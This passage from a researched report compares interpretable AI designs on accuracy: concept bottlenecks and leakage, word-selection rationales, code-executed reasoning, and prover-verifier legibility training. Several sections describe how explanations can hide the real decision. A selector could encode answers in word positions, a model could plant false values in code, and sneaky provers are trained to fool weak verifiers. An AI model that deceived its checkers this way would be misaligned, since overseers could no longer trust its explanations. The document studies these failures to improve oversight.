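The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds of the photographs changed. Koh and colleagues cut out every bird and pasted it onto a new scene, matching each species to one type of scene for training and then changing the pairings for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the bottlenecks misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so the concept appears against several backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The test was deliberately extreme, and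 the advantage might not hold for other concepts or other changes.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish on the X-ray for a bone spur can correct the bone spur score, and the model recalculates the grade. Nobody can do this with an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the concepts from ordinary networks after training, they got 9.3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

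The corrections were simulated by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, well below that of any model without corrections. The recorded values came mostly from a single radiologist, which suggests that one doctor working with the model might do better than either alone, but testing this would take a study with real doctors.

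Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours. They chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. The simulation also assumed that the person making corrections never misjudges an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

Corrections worked best with independent training, because f had learned from true concepts and corrections supply true concepts. Without corrections, the independent model was less accurate than the joint one on birds. Which version is better therefore depends on whether a person will be there to make corrections.

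### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell apart two species of sparrow, and the only concept on its list is "streaked breast", which applies to both. The correct value of that concept is "yes" for every photograph, so a model that relied on it alone could only guess and would be right half the time.

Now suppose that g gives photographs of A a score of 0.9 and photographs of B a score of 0.6. Both scores mean "yes", so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. If f answers "A" whenever the score is above 0.75, it also identifies the species with 100% accuracy. The difference between 0.9 and 0.6 has nothing to do with how streaked the birds' breasts are, so f is relying on leakage.

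Using the named concept doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here, but accuracy would fall to 50% if the developer rounded the scores to 0 or 1. Leakage also means that correcting a score can introduce an error. If a birdwatcher confirms the streaks in a photograph of species B and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, the classifier's answer will change from right to wrong.

Joint training encourages this. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions, lowering B's score from 0.9 to 0.6 adds about 0.2 to the average concept error. It can remove up to 0.69 from the species error, which is the error of a coin-flip guess. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error by λ = 0.01 on birds, so the 0.2 would count as only 0.002. Even at λ = 1, removing the full 0.69 would outweigh the added 0.2.

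*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on artificial data with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if either concept was. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiment, a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when they replaced its concept scores with the true values.

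Some of the joint model's four-point lead over the independent one on birds may therefore come from leakage. When Koh and colleagues fed f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded raw scores, the joint model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4% and corrections worked better. They suspected the error rose because probabilities made training harder. The joint model was also slightly better at predicting the concepts, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

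### Meaningless concepts and the number of effective concepts

Leakage can be total if both steps are weighted sums. Suppose the image network describes a picture with two numbers, z1 and z2, and the developer labels z1 + z2 "wing colour" and z1 − z2 "beak shape". A classifier that works directly from the two numbers might use 3z1 + z2. The bottleneck can produce the same total by adding twice the "wing colour" to the "beak shape", and it can match any other weighted sum of z1 and z2 in the same way, whatever the concepts are called.

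Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that if a network describes a picture with d numbers, d concepts with randomly drawn weights are enough to reproduce any weighted sum of those numbers exactly. With fewer than d random concepts, the upper limit on the error shrinks steadily as the number of concepts approaches d.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in practice in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. On 100 ImageNet categories, bottlenecks of this kind were more than 85% accurate even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. To keep the two stages from merging into one, the paper's method inserts a step that isn't a weighted sum between the picture and the concept scores. Accuracy then depends on whether the concepts are relevant, but a relevant concept's score can still leak information in the way the sparrow score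 did.

Another remedy is to let each answer depend on only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues measure this by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. If f may use only five concepts per class, it can't rebuild a hidden description of the picture from hundreds of small contributions, and a person can read all five.

One paper compared bottleneck methods on five image benchmarks at an average of five effective concepts. Its own method beat the others by between 4.27% and 51.09%, and by between 0.45% and 29.78% when averaged over several limits on the number of concepts. Some competitors evidently needed many concepts to be accurate, which a comparison without a limit would have hidden. These comparisons are only between bottlenecks, so they don't show how far the best one falls short of a black box.

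Even a limit of five doesn't remove all leakage. Srivastava and colleagues produced concept labels automatically by asking a language model to list visual features for each class, then having an object detector search each photograph for the features listed for its class. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not for ravens, a raven never gets that label, however black its wings are, so the label partly encodes the species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that labels produced separately for each class cause leakage.

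### Richer scores and automatic concepts

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) proposed a design meant to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Each concept gets two lists of numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The model estimates the probability that the concept is present, mixes the two lists in that proportion and passes the mixture to f, which predicts the label. To correct a concept, a person sets the probability to 0 or 1, which selects one of the lists. Training randomly replaces some of the estimated probabilities with the true values, so that the model learns to use corrections.

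Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report accuracy as good as or better than that of standard networks without concepts, and larger gains from corrections than in ordinary bottlenecks. But the network computes new lists for every picture. With 16 numbers per list, 112 concepts would pass 1,792 numbers to f, and a person would see only the 112 probabilities. Parisini and colleagues tested these models and concluded that their accuracy comes mainly from the extra information in the lists. On that evidence, the design still trades interpretability for accuracy.

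Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so other researchers get them from language models. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for sentences describing each class, then used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score how well each sentence fits a photograph. Across 11 datasets, with one training picture per class, their bottleneck was 11.7% more accurate than a black-box classifier that also used CLIP's representation of the picture. With more data, the two were comparable. The bottleneck's lead with one picture may come from GPT-3's knowledge of what each class looks like, which the black-box classifier lacked, since a single photograph gives little information about a class.

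Concepts from a language model can also be useless for the task. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" among the concepts of an earlier image classifier. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* adds that such lists may not contain enough information to predict the label, and that researchers have responded by putting uninterpretable components back into the model to recover accuracy. Its method instead extracts and names the concepts that a black box has already learned.

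The same design works inside language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer of named concepts and a final weighted sum to a pretrained model. It reports that the modified model matched standard black boxes in classifying and generating text, and that its explanations scored 1.5 times as high for faithfulness as those of earlier methods. Matching accuracy is weak evidence that models lose no capability by using named concepts, because the image classifiers that used Roman law were accurate too. A better test would be to replace the concepts with meaningless ones and measure how much accuracy drops.

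### Is leakage always a fault?

Parisini and colleagues think leakage makes a model less interpretable than it seems, and can make it unsafe. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so during training the score for tumour grade may come to include signs of spread. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for a reason that has nothing to do with the grade.

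They measure leakage by how much more the predicted scores reveal about the label than the true concepts do. In the sparrow example, the score reveals everything about the species, while the true concept reveals nothing. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates a similar quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then taking the second classifier's advantage as the leakage. The measure was tested mostly on artificial data, and it sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible in theory.

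In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. They add a penalty for any variation in the score that the concept doesn't explain. In the sparrow example, this would push 0.9 and 0.6 towards the same value.

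Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), one of the designers of concept embedding models, replied in June with *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks and leaves the information about each concept in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept.

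His main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independent bottleneck was 47.6% accurate. A second model had 500 extra unlabelled numbers that f could also use, and was penalised in training for wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. It was 73.3% accurate, benefited more from corrections and predicted the concepts about as well as the first.

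Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the leaky model used the concepts in the same way. He compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. He therefore asks by what definition the leaky model is less interpretable, and says many claims against leakage cannot be tested because they include no such definition.

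The explanation may account for less of the result. The two models' most important weights may agree, but nearly 26 points of accuracy come from numbers that no one can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but points out that the independent model's list was just as incomplete. That is a good argument for using the leaky model when accuracy matters most. But 73.3% overstates how accurate a model is when it must decide through named concepts, because that requirement no longer restricts most of what f can use.

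A later proof weakens his claim about corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga himself and one of Parisini's co-authors, proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both of his conditions and still give much worse predictions after a correction. The concept may be wrong in a way that the rest of the model has learned to compensate for, so correcting it alone can make the prediction worse.

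They then trained models with unlabelled numbers on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. The increases were small on average, but they matter because a busy doctor is likely to correct two or three concepts and stop. Adding a penalty on any correction that raises the error reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy, which stayed at about 78% throughout.

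### How complete the list is

A concept list is complete if someone who knew which concepts were truly present would learn nothing more about the label from the picture. The X-ray list comes close because doctors define the grade largely by those ten concepts. The bird list is complete by construction, as Espinosa Zarlenga points out. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. Each species has its own profile of 112 attributes, which is almost a code for its name.

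The accuracy lost on birds with the full list must therefore come mainly from mistakes in predicting the attributes. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of them wrong, or nearly four per photograph, which can be enough to confuse two similar species. Better image networks could reduce this loss, but they couldn't distinguish species that have identical entries on the list of 22. The independent bottleneck's accuracy was 76.0% with all 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' experiment and 47.6% with 22 in Espinosa Zarlenga's. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but most of the gap is probably due to the missing attributes.

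A developer can estimate this part of the loss in accuracy before building a bottleneck by training a classifier on the true concepts alone. If that classifier reaches only 60% accuracy, a bottleneck that keeps to the meaning of its concepts is unlikely to do much better, and one that reaches 85% is probably leaking. She can then look for pairs of classes that the concepts fail to separate and ask an expert what distinguishes them. For the two sparrows, the expert might name the colour of the crown, and adding it to the list would let the model tell them apart without hiding anything in the score for streaks. In the biopsy example, adding another feature of the biopsy wouldn't fill the gap. The developer would have to give the model a body scan as well, or accept that it can't recommend a treatment on its own.

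## What does it cost a language model to show exactly which words or steps decided its answer?

People already understand the words in a text, so a developer can make a text classifier readable without writing a list of concepts. She can let the classifier use only a few words of each text and show people those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes such a system, built from two neural networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, which researchers call the rationale. A classifier then predicts the answer from the rationale alone.

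### Learning which words to pick

Lei and colleagues trained their system on beer reviews, whose writers had given star ratings for look, smell and other qualities. Nobody had marked the words that justified the ratings, so the selector had to learn from the ratings alone. Let z_t be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. Let y be the true rating and ŷ the rating that the classifier predicts from the selected words, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average of

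(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The λ₁ term penalises every selected word. The λ₂ term penalises every place where the selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

In a review of about 60 words, one reviewer praised a beer's "very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and gave it five stars for look. The table shows the total for four possible selections, with λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, both within the range Lei and colleagues used. The predicted ratings are invented.

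| Selection | Predicted rating | Squared error | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A six-word phrase about the colour | 4.5 stars | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0130 |
| Six scattered words | 4.5 stars | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.0190 |
| All 60 words | 5 stars | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| No words | 3.5 stars | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |

The phrase has the lowest total, although the classifier would predict the rating perfectly from the whole review. If the developer cut both penalties to a third of their size, the phrase would total 0.0110 and the whole review 0.0060. The selector would then learn to pick the whole review, and people would learn nothing from the rationale.

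Training is difficult because a 60-word review has 2⁶⁰ possible selections, more than a billion billion. Lei and colleagues drew a few selections at random for each review and adjusted the selector to make the ones with low totals more likely. It is hard to tell from one total which of the selected words helped, so the results vary a lot. When other researchers trained this system five times on short film-review sentences, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending only on the random starting point.

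The two networks also have to learn to work together. The classifier learns from whatever words it receives, so it may adapt to a poor early selection, and training then does little to improve the selector. Some later systems add further penalties to prevent this, while *FR* (2022) has the two networks share the part that processes the text.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no choice about each word with a gate that can be partly open. For each word, their method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With one typical setting, the gate is fully closed (0) 16% of the time and fully open (1) 21% of the time. Because the gate can vary smoothly, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the selector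 would change the error, instead of relying on trial and error. The developer can also set a target for the share of words selected.

A gate can stay partly open after training, and the classifier then receives a weakened version of the word. The amount of weakening could carry information that the word itself doesn't, much as the exact size of a concept score can.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has four steps:

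1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts.
2. Use that classifier to score how important each word seems.
3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken span with the highest total score, up to a fixed length.
4. Train a new classifier that receives only the words kept.

The importance scores may be poor explanations of the original classifier, but the guarantee still holds because the new classifier never receives the rest of the text.

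### Accuracy when most of the text is missing

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a full-text baseline on five tasks. Every system used BERT, a language model from 2018, or one of its variants. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. The table shows the best variant of FRESH and of Lei and colleagues' method on each task, which slightly favours those two methods.

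| Task | Average length | Share of words kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of a news item | 30 words | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Result of a medical trial | 349 words | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a long film review | 728 words | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is right | 297 words | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

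FRESH's score fell by between 0.01 and 0.09. The largest drop, from 0.90 to 0.81, nearly doubled the errors. It was on single sentences, where keeping 20% of the words leaves about three. Three words from "not nearly as dull as the title suggests" could give the wrong impression, while 218 words from a long review usually include several clear judgements. The number of words kept may therefore matter more than the percentage, though five tasks are too few to establish this.

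Bastings and colleagues' method did much worse in this comparison, scoring 0.60 on the sentences and 0.44 on the passages. These scores probably overstate the loss from its design, because Jain and colleagues cut its selections to the fixed length, so its classifier received texts unlike those it was trained on. In Bastings and colleagues' own test, which sorted sentences into five levels of sentiment, the method was 45.8% accurate with about 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for a network that read everything. It did worse when it kept fewer words.

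Selecting words can even improve results when much of the text is irrelevant. Lei and colleagues also tested their system on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. They used a score out of 100 that is higher when the similar questions rank near the top. The full body of the question scored 53.0, a selection of 12% of its words scored 54.6, and a selection of 33% scored 55.6. The titles alone, which are people's own summaries of their questions, scored 60.0. Another version of the selector scored only 52.6 with 20% of the words, so the gains over the full body are small and depend on the selector.

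### The ERASER benchmark

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. They tested several systems whose classifiers received only selected parts of the text, and one system per task that received the whole text. The table gives the best selection system for each task. Scores are macro F1, except for the commonsense questions, which use accuracy.

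| Task | Average length | Selection only | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 words | 0.917 | 0.960 |
| Commonsense questions | 28 words | 0.477 | 0.487 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is right | 303 words | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Whether a source supports a claim | 327 words | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 774 words | 0.920 | 0.970 |
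| Yes-or-no questions about an encyclopedia article | 3,583 words | 0.544 | 0.471 |
| Result of a medical trial, from the full article | 4,761 words | 0.708 | 0.429 |

On the two tasks with the longest texts, the selection systems did much better than the systems that read whole articles. BERT could not read more than 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network for the whole articles. A selector could pick out the relevant sentences and pass them to BERT. Much of the gain probably came from using BERT instead of the older network. Current language models can read whole articles, so a developer shouldn't expect the same gain today.

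On the other five tasks, the best selection system ranged from slightly ahead to 0.05 behind. No single method did well on all of them. A pipeline of two BERT models, one to pick the evidence and one to answer, was the best at checking claims but scored only 0.733 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. That task often depends on how all the words of two short sentences fit together, so few words can be left out.

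High accuracy doesn't show that the selected words justify the answer. On the commonsense questions, Lei and colleagues' method scored 0.477 when it learned from the words people had marked and 0.476 when it didn't, even though training had failed in the second case and the method selected none of the marked words.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to answer from the selected words alone, using 100 texts for each of two tasks. On film reviews, people answered correctly about 92% of the time with FRESH's spans and 84% with random spans of the same length. On the passages, they answered correctly 69% of the time with FRESH's spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with words that other people had marked. FRESH lost only 0.01 in score on the passages, but the words it selected helped people little more than random ones.

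### How a selection can hide the decision

Some systems use a selector to pick words from a text and a classifier that receives only those words. Researchers often call these systems faithful by construction, because the classifier can't use a word it never receives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that this guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole text before it picks anything.

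A selector could pick the first word of every review it classes as positive and the last word of every review it classes as negative. The classifier would then only need to learn where the word came from. The system could be as accurate as one that reads the whole text, even though the highlighted word explains nothing. Training the selector and classifier together doesn't prevent this, because it rewards any selection that leads to the right answer. Even a short selection leaves plenty of room for such a code, since a selector can pick three words from a 17-word sentence in 680 ways and needs only two of those ways to signal positive or negative.

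Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the selected words can reveal a system's answer by training a separate network to predict the answer from those positions alone. On news items with four possible topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, this network was right 41% of the time for Lei and colleagues' method, 42% for Bastings and colleagues' and 35% for FRESH. Some of the improvement over guessing may come from the length of the text, which the positions also reveal, rather than from the choice of words.

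In another test, they predicted the answers from simple counts, such as the numbers of commas and capital letters. Counts from the full news items gave 41% accuracy, and counts from the selected words gave 43% to 48%. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results leave open the possibility that the classifiers use these signals but don't prove it. The signal from FRESH was weaker, as one would expect if training the parts separately made a shared code less likely. But its importance scores come from a network that has learned the task, so its selections can still reflect an answer.

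A selection can mislead people even if it contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classes the review as negative and passes only the word "disappointed" to the classifier, which also labels the review negative. A person who reads the highlight sees an understandable mistake about one word and cannot discover the prejudice that caused it.

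The measured losses may therefore be too small, as they can be when concept scores leak.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal, a classifier reads the whole text and answers, and a selector then looks for a few words that lead the same classifier to the same answer. Selecting the words can't lower accuracy because the answer is already fixed. People can rely on the highlighted words as evidence that supports the answer, but not as a full record of what determined it. A developer who needs that record still has to restrict what the classifier reads and accept any loss of accuracy.

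### Reasoning steps that a program executes

A language model can do something similar with its reasoning by writing steps that a separate program carries out. In an ordinary chain of thought, nothing forces the answer to follow from the text, and even newer reasoning models are not entirely faithful, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's working on a problem about selling toys ended with a total of $200, but the model gave the answer as 0.

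In Lyu and colleagues' method, the language model only translates the question into code. It breaks the question into smaller ones, written as comments in plain English, and writes code to answer each. A solver, an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same code, then runs the code to produce the answer. For example, to find out whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes that an apple's density is about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre, that water's is 1, and that an object sinks only if it is denser than water. The solver compares the two densities and returns "no".

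The method beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten benchmarks when tested with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

| Type of task | What the solver does | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Runs the arithmetic | 6.3% |
| Plans for a household robot | Searches for a series of actions | 3.4% |
| Questions that combine several facts | Applies logical rules | 5.5% |
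| Family relationships in a short story | Combines relationships | 21.4% |

These gains are relative, so a 5.5% increase from a starting accuracy of 70% would be about four percentage points. Lyu and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not have to reduce performance.

The largest gain comes from the least even comparison, on family relationships, where the researchers gave the solver a set of rules, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson. The model that wrote ordinary chains of thought had to supply these rules itself and apply them without error over as many as ten steps. A fairer baseline would be a model that received the same rules and could use the same solver, but didn't have to show its steps. Without that baseline, the results show that a solver helped, but not whether having to show the steps reduced the model's capability.

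The results are also old. Lyu and colleagues used Codex and GPT-4 and reported more than 95% accuracy on six of the benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a solver probably adds less on school maths than it did in 2023. It might still help with long calculations or searches through many possibilities, but we would need a new comparison to know how much.

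The translation can also lose information that a person would take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a problem in which anyone who reads a book gains knowledge and Harry has read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry has gained knowledge. The solver returns "uncertain" because the translation omitted the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A model that answered in plain English could have used both facts without stating them.

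*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that small mistakes in translating a problem into a program can ruin the answer, and that the solver's search can grow exponentially as problems become more complex. Some systems reduce translation mistakes by writing several programs and taking the most common answer, but that uses more computing power and leaves people with more programs to check.

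The guarantee has the same gap here as with selected words. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes Lyu and colleagues' method as verifiably faithful by construction, but Lyu and colleagues claim this only for the step from code to answer, not for the translation into code. If the model's hidden calculations already favour "yes" for the apple, the model could write a density of 1.2 into the code, and the solver would run that code correctly and return the wrong answer. The English comments don't have to match the code either, so a reader who can't program may be following a different argument from the one the solver ran.

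Unlike a highlighted word, a density is a claim that people can look up. Someone who knows that apples float can find the wrong density in the program, correct it and run the program again. Checking is harder when the model has turned a vague question into precise rules, because a reader must judge whether the rules match the question's meaning.

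## What does it cost to train a language model to give solutions that others can check?

Lyu and colleagues could leave the last step to a program because their language model wrote code. Most of what language models write is prose, which a person or another model has to judge. Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model could judge, then tested whether people also found them easier to judge. They used word problems from primary-school maths. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

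### How the prover-verifier game works

The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores them. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both had already had some light training on maths, including derivations written by people. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to an existing collection and split the total in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round then has two phases:

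1. The verifier studies solutions by the prover, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning. Its instructions assign it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

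The next round starts with fresh copies of both models. The only change is that the verifier's training data now includes solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, so old tricks stop working. In OpenAI's published examples for the age problem, a sneaky solution from the first round gave 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both of the third-round multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

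Kirchner and colleagues motivate the design with a theorem about a game in which the verifier's scoring rule is set first and the prover then chooses its best reply in each role. The scoring rule is chosen with those replies in mind. They prove that if the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, this game would have a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Real language models can't represent every function, and training may never reach such an outcome.

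### Working through the reward

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the solutions the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ when it doesn't.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the age problem, with made-up scores that average 1. In real training the two roles would produce different solutions, but using the same four for both makes the rewards easy to compare.

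| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (45), clear steps | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong answer (75), plausible steps | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right answer (45), confusing steps | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer (36), obvious slip | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a confusing solution with the right answer gets a lower reward than a plausible solution with the wrong one. This breaks a condition of the theorem, which requires every solution that suits the role to get a higher reward than every solution that doesn't. It may also explain some of the method's loss of accuracy, since the reward discourages the prover from using a correct approach that it can't explain well.

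Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first. A solution earns the verifier's score if it fits the prover's role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one, and −2 otherwise. The helpful prover would therefore earn 0.5 for the confusing right answer and −2 for the plausible wrong one. Training went worse with this reward, because the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without looking for mistakes. A very small model could distinguish the two provers' solutions throughout this training, whereas with the first reward it could do little better than guess by the last round.

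### What happened to accuracy and legibility

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same prover with a reward only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

In the main test of legibility, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit tiredness and practice effects. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. They left out problems that a prover always solved or always failed in 128 attempts, about a third of the problems in each round, so the results concern problems of medium difficulty for the model.

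The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate at judging the baseline's solutions, especially on problems the baseline often got wrong, where checking is most useful. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately, until they were as legible as the starting model's.

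A model trained to give checkable solutions was less accurate than a baseline trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the checkable model's accuracy at about 60% and the baseline's at about 80%. According to OpenAI, checkability training produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone did, which would put the starting model at about 40%. The loss of 20 percentage points doubles the number of wrong answers, from about 20 per hundred problems to about 40.

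Clearer solutions may not reduce the number of mistakes that get past a hurried reader. The checkable prover gives twice as many wrong answers as the baseline. Contractors' error rate was nearly double on the baseline's solutions, and if that also holds for wrong solutions alone, readers would miss about as many wrong answers from one model as from the other. But the difference in error rates could well be larger for wrong solutions, since the baseline's legibility fell most on the problems it found hard. Readers would then miss fewer wrong answers from the checkable prover.

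The researchers could also have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read. They say they know of no principled way to choose that point. Without measurements of accuracy and legibility at intermediate points, nobody can tell how much of the 20-point gap would remain if the two models were equally legible.

### Where the legibility tax comes from

Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a legibility tax and cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike didn't use that phrase but wrote about a performance tax, the drop in a model's score on some capability after developers align it, or train it to behave as people want. The tax can be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, over the ordinary version with 175 billion.

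Leike thought it more natural to measure the tax by the extra computing needed to get the old score back. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and submit the better one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%.

Kirchner and colleagues did not measure how much extra computing it would take to raise their checkable prover's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but one of their experiments suggests that extra computing would help. They drew sets of solutions, half right and half wrong, and picked the one the verifier scored highest. In later rounds of training, that solution was right more often. A prover that wrote several solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest would therefore probably beat 60%. The experiment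 can't show how much computing it would need to reach 80%, because real sets of solutions are not half right.

How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival. Models that do AI safety research can bear a higher tax because they aren't competing for customers. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to 11%, and Leike thinks even a hundredfold increase could be acceptable in some circumstances.

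### How weak the verifier can be

People will often be weaker than the models whose work they check, so it matters how much weaker the verifier can be before the method stops working. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute.

| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility |
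| Between a thousandth and about a sixtieth | The helpful prover improved, and later sneaky provers needed longer to fool the verifier |
| Equal | The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

Training with the smallest verifier led the prover to write nonsense. In one solution to the age problem, it wrote a long passage about introducing "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then gave the father's age as 385 dollars. A verifier that small may be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one. The researchers suggest that training with a verifier the same size as the prover failed for a different reason: a sneaky prover can more easily guess the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

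The researchers offer these explanations tentatively because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Better settings might make training succeed with verifiers of other sizes.

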